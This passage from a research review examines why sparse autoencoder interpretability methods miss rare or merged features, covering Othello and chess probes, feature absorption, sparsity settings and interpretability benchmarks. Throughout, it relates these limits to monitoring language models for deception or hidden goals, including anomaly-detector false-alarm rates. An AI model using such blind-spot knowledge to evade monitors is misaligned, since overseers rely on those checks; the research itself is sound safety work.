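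The low scores for forks and pins are harder to attribute to the SAEs, because the probes reached only 0.68 and 0.67. Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not represent these concepts linearly, and it may not represent them at all.

Pins also show how browsing a dictionary can mislead. No latent detects pins in general with an F1 above 0.33, but the paper's examples of interpretable latents include a "pin detector" with precision above 0.95. This latent responds to moves that escape a diagonal check by creating a pin, wherever on the board this happens and whichever piece is pinned. Anyone who came across it would reasonably conclude that the SAE had found pins, but it misses most of them because they arise in other ways. A latent labeled "deception" could have the same fault, and there would be no program to count the cases it missed in ordinary text.

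Small differences in these scores deserve little weight. The breakdown by concept gives reconstruction of 0.67 and coverage of 0.41 for pieces on squares, but the main results give 0.85 and 0.48 for the same targets.

### What latents track at different layers

Many latents may not stand for single squares, so *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* trained SAEs on every layer of an OthelloGPT model to find what else they respond to. In the first layer, the latents that best classified squares mostly concerned corners and edges. In later layers, more of them concerned the centre, where discs flip often.

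The same study looked for latents that predict stability, a concept that earlier work had not examined. A disc is stable if no later move can flip it. These latents were most common in layers 2 to 4, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.95. But that score was for a corner, where every disc is stable, so a latent for "this corner is occupied" would score just as well. According to the study, its stability latents may be detecting corners and edges instead. The pattern also varied between two training runs.

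*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis on Othello with a smaller, six-by-six board, uses a stricter test. Zhang fitted a decision tree to each latent. The tree predicts when the latent fires from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the game, drawn from a set of about 700, such as whether a square holds an enemy disc or whether the last move flipped it. If a short tree predicts a latent almost perfectly, the tree is a readable description of it.

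In the first of the model's six layers, trees explained 36 percent of the latents with an F1 above 0.99. The share fell at every layer, reaching 7 percent in the last. By contrast, the accuracy of linear probes at reading the board rose from 79 percent in the first layer to 98 percent in the fifth. In the fifth layer, only 47 of the 460 latents that Zhang analysed met the 0.99 standard, too few to cover the small board's 72 combinations of square and owner even if each latent stood for a different one. At a standard of 0.90, the number rose to 272.

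Some of the best-explained latents had simple meanings. One fired only until somebody played on a particular square, so it detected that the square was empty. Empty squares were the easy target in Huben's search. Setting this latent to zero cut the model's probability of playing there by more than 90 percent at every step where the move was legal. Zhang had to change several latents at once to intervene on who owned a disc. In one position, zeroing ten latents connected with an enemy disc on a single square raised the probability of moves that would be legal only without that disc from 20 to 34 percent, while a control edit left it at 20 percent. All of these interventions were in one game, so they show that such latents can affect the model's moves but not how often they do.

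About 20 percent of the SAE latents remained unexplained by both single decision trees and a more powerful method that combines 100 trees. Zhang attributes most of this to the list of 700 facts, which may lack the concepts that these latents represent. Zhang also argues that the unexplained latents reflect the model and not a badly trained SAE, because the model predicts moves almost as well when the SAE's output replaces its activations. The preserved predictions don't fully establish this, because two SAEs can preserve the same predictions but divide the activations differently, and one may be easier to describe than the other.

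There is better evidence that the model itself uses combinations of squares. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, applied decision trees to the model's neurons, without an SAE. In the sixth of eight layers, short trees explained more than 70 percent of the variance in 913 of 2,048 neurons. Some of these neurons detect when a move becomes legal along a particular diagonal, which depends on the contents of several squares in a line.

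Singh and colleagues tested whether the model relies on such neurons by switching off the ones that matched a chosen pattern. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of the corresponding move fell below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of cases. When the same move was legal because of a different pattern, this happened in only 0.8 percent of cases. So the neurons have the specific effect that the trees suggest, although the model can usually reach the same prediction in other ways.

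This partly vindicates the SAEs, because in the later layers a latent for a combination of squares may accurately describe something the model computes. The difficulty remains for someone who needs to know about one square.

### Detecting illegal moves

The contents of a square are very different from the features that matter for AI risk. An illegal move is somewhat more similar, since it breaks a rule. Cao and colleagues distinguished three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any discs, and making a move that would be legal only for the other player. They replaced one move in each of a set of legal games with an illegal one and left the other moves unchanged. As a control, they replaced the same move with a different legal one.

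A linear probe trained on labelled examples separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94, so the model's activations contain a good signal of illegality. Detecting a violation without having seen one before is harder, and someone monitoring an AI system for a new kind of misbehaviour may have to do this.

For this, Cao and colleagues built a detector that needs only legal games. It measures how far the activation *z* moves between one turn and the next:

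$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1}\rVert_2$$

The detector compares this distance with the average at the same point in legal games. It then compares four steps on each side of the suspect move to check whether the steps become unusually short from that move onwards. On the model's raw activations, it reached an AUROC of 0.68. It did best on moves that trapped no discs (0.76) and worst on moves to occupied squares (0.60).

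The researchers then replaced each activation with the latent activations of an SAE and measured the distance between those instead. Several of their eight SAE designs did better than the raw activations. The best, a Gated SAE, reached about 0.75. A Gated SAE computes whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. The 0.75 is probably a little high because it is the best of eight results on the same games.

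An SAE can therefore help when there are no labelled examples, but it recovers only about a quarter of the difference between the simple detector and the probe. That gain comes from all the latents together, so it is not evidence that any single latent represents "illegal move".

Such a detector would also be impractical when violations are rare. At the threshold that Cao and colleagues chose for raw activations, the detector catches 66 percent of illegal moves and wrongly flags 32 percent of legal ones. Among 10,000 moves of which 100 are illegal, it would raise about 3,200 alarms, and only 66 would be correct. Each alarm would also come late, since the detector needs the next few moves as input.

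The comparison with AI misbehaviour is also limited because the researchers inserted the illegal moves themselves. The test shows whether the model's activations register a violation in the game it is reading, not whether they reveal that the model is about to break a rule. OthelloGPT seldom makes illegal moves, and 885 of the 1,000 games it generated by itself were legal throughout.

### From board games to language models

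Board games provide exact labels, so researchers can check the measures themselves by comparing a score with that of an untrained model and noticing when a score uses the wrong divisor. They can also compare training methods on something closer to the real goal than reconstruction error. Karvonen and colleagues used their measures to assess p-annealing, a change to the sparsity penalty. The penalty on each latent activation *f* is proportional to *f* raised to the power *p*. Training begins with *p* = 1, the usual penalty, and gradually lowers *p* to 0.2, so that the penalty depends less on how strongly latents fire and more on how many do. P-annealing improved coverage over the standard method and matched Gated SAEs, which need more computation.

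It is less certain that a design's success in board games predicts its success elsewhere. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) tested Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries, on both a language model and board games. On the language model, Gemma 2 2B, they were much better than other designs at keeping general latents intact. On the board games, they showed no clear advantage in coverage or reconstruction. They did as well as the other designs with up to about 150 active latents, and slightly worse with more.

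Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the model's size may explain the poorer results, since 150 latents are a lot for activations of only 512 numbers. The targets may also matter. Matryoshka SAEs are meant for concepts that contain narrower ones, as "punctuation mark" contains "comma", and the squares of a board have no such hierarchy. Researchers who compared SAE designs only by their board-game scores would have had no reason to choose this one.

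The larger problem is that the Othello targets are so alike. Every square on the board plays the same role in the rules, and each holds a disc in a large share of positions. Coverage weights all the targets equally, so a dictionary that misses one of the 128 targets loses less than 1 percent of its score. Someone looking for a hidden goal may care about a single feature that is almost never active, and an average over ordinary features is weak evidence about the chance of finding it. Chess concepts are more varied. Among those that a probe could read well, scores ranged from near-perfect for en passant to no better than an untrained model's for a possible check.

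## Why training favours frequent features and combinations of features

In Othello and chess, many of the latents that failed to track a single square tracked several squares at once. One reason is that the training loss is often lower when one latent represents several features that occur together. The loss also depends far more on common features than on rare ones, which is a problem for anyone looking for a rare feature such as deception.

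### The cost of missing a rare feature

Suppose that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each of length 1:

$$x = \sum_i b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

Here *b* is 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and *c* is its strength. If an SAE has no way to represent feature *i*, the reconstruction lacks the piece *c*ᵢ*f*ᵢ whenever the feature is present, which adds *c*ᵢ² to the squared error. (This assumes that no other latent points in a similar direction and fills part of the gap.) If the feature is present with probability *p*ᵢ, its average contribution to the error is

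$$p_i\,\mathbb{E}[c_i^2]$$

If one feature is present on one input in 16 (a probability of 10⁻¹·²) and an equally strong one is present on one input in about 316,000 (10⁻⁵·⁵), missing the common feature adds about 20,000 times as much to the average reconstruction error. The added error is proportional to the square of the feature's strength, so the rare feature would have to be about 140 times as strong to matter equally.

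Korznikov and colleagues used this range of probabilities in their test with 3,200 known features. They gave the features random directions in a 100-dimensional space and spread the logarithms of the probabilities evenly over the range, so about 20 features were present at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, enough to represent every feature. The three designs that recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features were JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies its limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. Ordinary TopK recovered 43 percent, but also found mainly the frequent features.

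Missing these features barely lowers the SAE's explained variance. With these probabilities, the most frequent 8 percent of features produce about 55 percent of the variance, while the rarer half produce about 0.7 percent. An SAE could miss that half and still explain more than 99 percent of the variance.

In a second version of the test, every feature had the same probability. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, so its drop to 43 percent in the other version must come from the unequal frequencies. The other three designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost no features (BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200). Unequal frequencies can't explain this failure. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on each input leaves less room for other ways of rebuilding the activations. They also found that even partly random dictionaries can rebuild the activations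 of real models fairly well.

An SAE may therefore miss a rare safety feature. Suppose a feature for deliberate deception is present on one token in a million. In a training run of 500 million tokens, a common size in research, it would appear about 500 times. Those examples might be enough to train a probe, but they would contribute almost nothing to the SAE's loss. Anthropic's researchers saw a related frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet. Training the SAE on text where the feature is more common would increase its contribution to the loss, but researchers would need to know where to find such text.

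The synthetic test is simpler than a real language model in that its features occur independently of one another and the rare ones are no stronger than the common ones. A real model may represent a rare feature strongly if that feature has a large effect on the next token, which might be why one chess latent could detect en passant so well. The test also packs 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions, so a feature's closest neighbour typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with it, which makes features hard to tell apart. The recovery percentages are therefore a poor guide to language models. The effect of frequency on the loss is more likely to carry over, because it follows from the squared error that nearly all SAEs minimise.

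### Why merging two features lowers the loss

Suppose two features at right angles are both present with strength 1. An SAE with a separate latent for each feature reconstructs the activation perfectly when both latents fire at 1, and the sparsity penalty is 2λ. An SAE with a single latent that points halfway between the two features also reconstructs it perfectly. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so this latent fires at about 1.41, and the penalty is only about 1.41λ. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but its training also favours the merged latent, because it takes up one of the *k* places instead of two.

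If the features also occur separately, the SAE needs more latents to benefit from combining them. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of pictures of shapes, with three possible shapes and three possible colours. An SAE needs six latents to represent the colours and shapes separately, and two are active for each picture. With nine latents, it can have one for each combination, such as "red triangle", and only one is active for each picture. Each of the nine is easy to interpret, but none represents red in general.

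A dictionary has a limited number of latents, so a latent for a combination of features takes the place of another latent. Suppose that λ is 0.1 and all features have strength 1. Adding a latent for a feature that the dictionary lacks lowers the loss by about 0.90 each time the feature occurs. If two features already have their own latents, adding a merged latent for the pair lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time they occur together. The merged latent therefore lowers the total loss more if the pair occurs more than about 16 times as often as the missing feature. Many pairs of common features will exceed this threshold if the missing feature occurs once in a million tokens.

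So only some of the latents in a larger dictionary represent rarer features that a smaller one missed. In an experiment cited by Bussmann and colleagues, Leask and colleagues doubled the size of a dictionary and found that only a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts. The rest were sparser versions of concepts that the smaller one already covered.

### First letters and feature absorption

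Merging can do more harm when one feature implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so a model may represent "starts with S" whenever it represents "short". An SAE can then add the "starts with S" direction to its latent for "short" and leave its "starts with S" latent off for that word. This is called feature absorption, and it needs no extra latents.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that absorption lowers the loss in a simple case. They considered a parent feature and a child feature that never occurs without it. Let δ be the share of the parent's direction that the child's latent takes over, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. The reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ, but the average penalty, leaving out λ, is

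$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{parent alone}}$$

This falls steadily as δ rises, so training moves towards full absorption. The proof lets the child's direction grow longer without a penalty. If all directions must have length 1, the factor 2 − δ becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41.

The same thing happened when Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present. Absorption was partial when 5 percent of the child's appearances were without the parent, with the parent's latent firing at 0.67 instead of 1 whenever both were present. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no penalty on activations, also showed absorption.

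"A is for Absorption" looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B using the first letter of a word, which a program can label exactly. The researchers gave the model a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and asked for its first letter. They trained a probe for each of the 26 letters on the activations at the new word. Then, in each Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, they found the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to each probe. No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did.

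In layer 3, latent 6510 of one SAE seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the S probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

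Chanin and colleagues checked whether the model was using this information. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Latent 1085 had a far larger effect than any other. After they removed the S direction from latent 1085, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. So the model was getting the first letter of "short" from a latent that anyone browsing the dictionary would have labelled "short".

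To measure how often this happens, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which no latent for the letter fired. They counted such a word as absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and pointed partly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified words that were counted this way. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, and it varied a lot between letters. The true rate is probably higher, because the count leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorption.

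As with the pin detector in chess, examples alone don't reveal the gap. The examples for latent 6510 all start with S, but they don't show that the latent fails to fire on "short". Bussmann and colleagues found a similar gap in a small model trained on children's stories. One latent in a dictionary of 300 fired on female words and names, but the corresponding latent in a dictionary of 1,000 no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

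If a dictionary had a general latent for deception and another for a common kind of lie, such as a false alibi, the general latent might not activate on lies of that kind.

### The effect of setting L0 too low

The choice of L0 affects which directions an SAE learns, though researchers usually treat it as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that an SAE learns the wrong directions when its L0 is below the number of features present. Their smallest example had five features at right angles, with two present on average. One of the five tended to occur with each of the others. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features exactly. At 1.8, the latents for the other four features each picked up part of the fifth, even though training started from the correct answer.

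Mixing features helps because the SAE has too few active latents to cover every feature present. A latent can partly compensate by including some of the features that usually occur with its own. When two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a little "not Harry Potter".

A larger example had 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the 50 true directions had an error of 4.88. A researcher choosing between them by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct dictionary. Setting L0 too low caused mixing in all the latents. Setting it too high also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct. Lowering L0 during training from too high a value fully repaired the damage,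 but raising it from too low a value did not.

The right L0 for a language model is unknown. As a rough guide, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average similarity between the latents' directions, which rises when many latents contain parts of the same features. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. In a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, small groups of latents also detected concepts best when L0 was near 200. Many public SAEs, including some in Qwen-Scope, have an L0 below 100.

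But an L0 of 200 won't suit every target. In the first-letter task, single latents did best with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. Latents for rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest values. At low settings, latents were usually right when they fired but missed many cases. At high settings, they missed fewer cases but were wrong more often when they fired. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that one L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

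### When an SAE can recover the true features

Better settings can't help if the activations don't contain enough information to identify the features. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, show that different sets of concepts can produce exactly the same distribution of activations. A method that uses only the activations then can't choose between those sets without further assumptions. Two features that always occur together are the simplest example. SAEs assume sparsity, so the theoretical question is how far that assumption can identify the features.

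In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the best solution for a simplified SAE that has no sparsity penalty and uses the same matrix for its encoder and decoder. They show that this SAE can lose features even when it has learned the right directions. In one example, three features point 120 degrees apart. If their true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. They prove that recovery is exact when features are so sparse that almost every input has at most one. Language models are far from this limit if an L0 of 200 is anywhere near right. As a remedy, they propose giving less weight in the loss to the dimensions where more features overlap.

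Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that a model has a fixed set of features and that an SAE has the right L0 and a loss close to the best possible. Under some further conditions, they prove that an SAE with *m* latents recovers feature *i* if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_{(j)}$$

where the sum runs over all features except the *m* most common, and *C* is a constant. Growing dictionaries should therefore keep the common features they already have and add rarer ones. The theorem also has a version for parents and children, which says that a large enough dictionary recovers both.

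They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 percent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in every larger one. They also followed the latent that best detected an initial "a". This is the share of cases it caught for four two-letter beginnings:

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
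|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The dictionary in the middle row had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each containing part of the direction for "a". The largest dictionary had the general latent again, as well as the specific ones. Having more latents therefore does not necessarily cause absorption.

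However, the largest dictionary also had an L0 of 128, compared with 32 for the two smaller ones. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries an L0 of 128 too, the dip disappeared. The low L0 was probably the main cause of the dip, which would fit the Gemma Scope results, where sparser dictionaries had more absorption. Nobody has yet shown the same recovery on the token-by-token activations that most safety work uses.

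The theorem also guarantees little about rare features. It covers a feature only if that feature is more frequent than all the features that don't fit in the dictionary combined. A feature present on one input in a million is covered only if the features left out are together rarer than that. If frequencies fall with the square of a feature's rank, a dictionary 100 times larger has only 10 times as many guaranteed features. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees, so they may still learn features it doesn't cover.

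The theorem also does not show that training will reach a loss close to the best possible. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs that were large enough to represent every feature, but three of the four designs missed most of them.

### Larger synthetic tests

Those features were independent, unlike real ones. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a child feature can be present only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" would require "dog". Some features also tend to occur together. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because researchers expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

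Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents, with an average F1 of about 0.88, although they were poor at reconstruction. Linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97. Every feature in this test is a single direction by design, so more complicated features cannot explain the SAEs' lower scores. Making features more strongly correlated raised the explained variance and slightly lowered F1, as expected from the argument about merging.

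Reconstruction was misleading in another way for matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what is still unexplained. These SAEs had the highest explained variance but poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the SAEs explained even more of the variance, because chance overlaps between feature directions improved reconstruction, but their F1 fell.

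The figure of 0.88 also overstates how well the SAEs find a feature chosen in advance. It averages over latents, scoring each against the feature it matches best, so features without a latent don't lower it. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at most a quarter of the features can have their own latent, and the most common features are the most likely to get one. Even the rarest features in this test are present on about one input in 2,000, roughly 160 times as often as the rarest in the test by Korznikov and colleagues.

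Researchers can also use known features to check the benchmarks for comparing SAEs on real models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection. Two of them remove the latents most closely tied to a concept and check what a probe can still detect. At some settings, both gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained, and one ranked SAEs in roughly the reverse order of their true quality. The most reliable measure trained probes on a few latents at a time across 113 datasets.

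Even that measure did not reliably distinguish between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, each from three random starting points. On many of the measures, a different variant scored best for each starting point. A researcher who tests a new design only once may therefore be unable to tell whether it reduces absorption or recovers rarer features.

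## Why an interpretable feature may be unimportant

People call a latent interpretable when they can describe what activates it. Such a latent may still play no part in computing the model's output, or have no bearing on a question such as whether the model is dangerous. For example, a latent that activates on passages about lying may have no effect on what the model writes. If it does have an effect, it may only help the model to continue crime novels, and it may be inactive when the model itself deceives a user.

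### How automated interpretability scoring works

A dictionary has too many latents for people to inspect, so researchers have language models inspect them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) divides the usual procedure into three stages. One language model writes a description of each latent from passages that activate it, another uses the description to predict when the latent fires, and the researchers average the results over many latents.

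In OpenAI's original 2023 version, GPT-4 predicted the latent's activation on every token, and the score was the correlation between its predictions and the real activations. Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI later replaced this with simpler questions that cost about 150 times less. In detection scoring, the language model predicts which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the language model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it.

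Korznikov and colleagues ran a detection test on 200 random latents from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 of its most strongly activating passages. A second copy then used the description to classify 100 passages by whether they activated the latent, which half of them did. The score is the share it classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

These scores do track how well people can describe latents. In *C²R* (2026), which used a similar procedure, the language model's judgments matched those of human raters 97.3 percent of the time. But scores from different papers are hard to compare because, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), most of their variance comes from choices in the scoring pipeline.

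The procedure doesn't measure how the model uses a latent. Cases that a latent misses also barely lower its score, because the passages that don't activate it come from random text. The "pin detector" in the chess model missed most pins, but the description "pins" would probably still score well, since few random positions contain a pin. Chanin also notes that researchers can't check this score on synthetic activations, where they know the true features, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

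Researchers can test a latent's effect separately. To calculate an "output score", *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a model continue openings such as "I think" while steering it with the latent or, for comparison, with random other latents. A language model then tries to pick out the text that fits the latent's description.

### Dictionaries with random parts

To find out how much an SAE has to learn to score well, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which they had fixed some parts at random values. They used three such baselines:

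- With a frozen decoder, each latent keeps a random direction, and training changes only when the latent fires and how strongly.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training changes only its threshold and its direction.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

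The main comparison used SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The best baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. In sparse probing, which tests how well the single most relevant latent identifies a concept such as a person's profession, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. For causal editing, they were 0.73 and 0.72. The causal editing score averages success at changing a chosen fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged. For example, an edit might copy latent activations from "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan, without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

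Each of these figures comes from whichever baseline did best on that measure. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything, as the scores for the BatchTopK design show:

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

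The soft-frozen decoder, which did best overall, is also the least random, and this baseline could have learned a good deal. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions is almost at right angles to any given feature of the model, so a latent can have a similarity of 0.8 with the random direction and about 0.6 with the feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Huben estimates that 0.6 is enough for a nearly perfect classifier. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the decoder's directions have practically no chance of matching a given feature, but they define a match as a similarity of 0.8.

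The frozen encoder is the most informative baseline for interpretability, because the score depends on when a latent fires, which the other two baselines can learn. Only about 30 percent of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. The score can therefore show whether an SAE has learned what its latents should respond to, but not whether their directions are right.

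The sparse probing result is more worrying for anyone searching a dictionary. Even with a frozen encoder, the best latent scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to chance matches in so large a dictionary. The trained SAE's lead of 0.72 to 0.69 is also smaller than 0.035, which Chanin considers the minimum reliable difference between two single runs of this test. Its lead was clearer when the probe could use five latents (0.85 against 0.80).

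Causal editing was a weak test outside the main setup. On a later layer of Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3 8B, every SAE, trained or frozen, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it preserves all the other facts but never changes the chosen one. One frozen SAE on Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained version.

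Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the frozen ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The claim in the paper's abstract that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also report the scores of the three baselines.

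### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

Another null test is to randomise the language model and train the SAE normally. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the random models had Pythia's weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, the paper also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same token had a different input each time it appeared.

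Researchers scored the interpretability of 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the versions with random weights overlapped at every layer tested, while the control scored close to chance. On the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Interpretability scores also separated trained from random weights in Anthropic's 2023 work on a one-layer model.

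A random model can produce interpretable latents because its input already has structure. Suppose that the embedding of a token is a sum of a few directions, *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a list of mostly zeros. Multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions are new, but the same few entries of *z* are still active. An SAE can therefore find a latent for the word "file" in a network that has learned nothing about files. Real models also contain nonlinear steps, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps preserved this kind of structure and might even have strengthened it.

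Defenders of SAEs replied that the score is at fault. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that latents for a single token are the easiest to score, because "activates on this token" is an easy rule to apply. The commenter added that all the examples of random-model latents in the paper's appendix were of this kind. The commenter also quoted Anthropic's 2023 paper, in which researchers examined their random model's latents by hand. They found many for single tokens, such as "span" and "nature", but could not make sense of the others.

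Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained model, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models. Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores don't show whether SAEs learn more from trained models than from random ones.

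The result therefore counts against the scores much more than against SAEs. It still undermines the common argument that an SAE must have found the model's own concepts because people can interpret its latents. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which help to explain their statistical structure, from features of the model, which its computations use. It argues that methods that decompose one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations. One of its authors agreed in the comments that this argument is not conclusive. Single-token latents in a random network are nevertheless a clear example of the problem.

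The board-game measures passed this test easily, since board reconstruction almost failed on random models. Heap and colleagues suggest that the data explains the difference, because concepts in language tend to be rare, which suits an SAE, while useful concepts in a board game need not be. The choice of targets probably also matters. Who owns a disc depends on a long series of moves, so no single token reveals it, and an untrained network hasn't learned to compute it. A feature can score well on interpretability by matching any pattern that a language model can describe, including one that takes no computation. To show that an SAE has found something the model learned, researchers should choose targets that a random model can't represent.

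### Interpretability and steering

One way to check that a latent affects the model is to steer with it, by adding its direction to the model's activations. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether more interpretable SAEs are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, across three language models, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels. From each SAE they took 100 latents with descriptions, such as "cake", and steered with each one while the model followed an ordinary instruction. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0.

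Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank coefficient, which is based on how often the more interpretable SAE of a pair is also the better one for steering. The coefficient is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The result was 0.298, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the rankings therefore agree on about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for unrelated rankings.

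The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a coefficient of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of 320 or more, no coefficient differed significantly from zero. The relationship was slightly negative among Gated SAEs, but this could be chance because there were only 18 SAEs of each design.

Many latents steer poorly even when their descriptions are clear, so Wang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose them. They amplified each latent and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. Choosing latents by this measure improved steering scores by about 53 percent over the best earlier method. After this selection, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared.

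These comparisons are between whole SAEs, so they do not show how well an individual latent's interpretability predicts its effect. Steering is also only one use of a latent. A latent used to monitor for deception needs to fire at the right times, and it could do this even if changing it had no effect on the model.

In preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) examined latents that seem alike but affect a model differently. The latents came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what the model's layers compute. Two of them fired on the word "green" and in similar contexts, and both made green-related words more likely. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing.

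The difference arose because the two latents were connected to different later latents. The one that had shown no effect was connected to latents for the numerical codes for colours in web pages. When the researchers asked the model for the code for green instead, suppressing this latent changed the answer to the code for blue. So the latent did affect the model, but its description did not indicate when.

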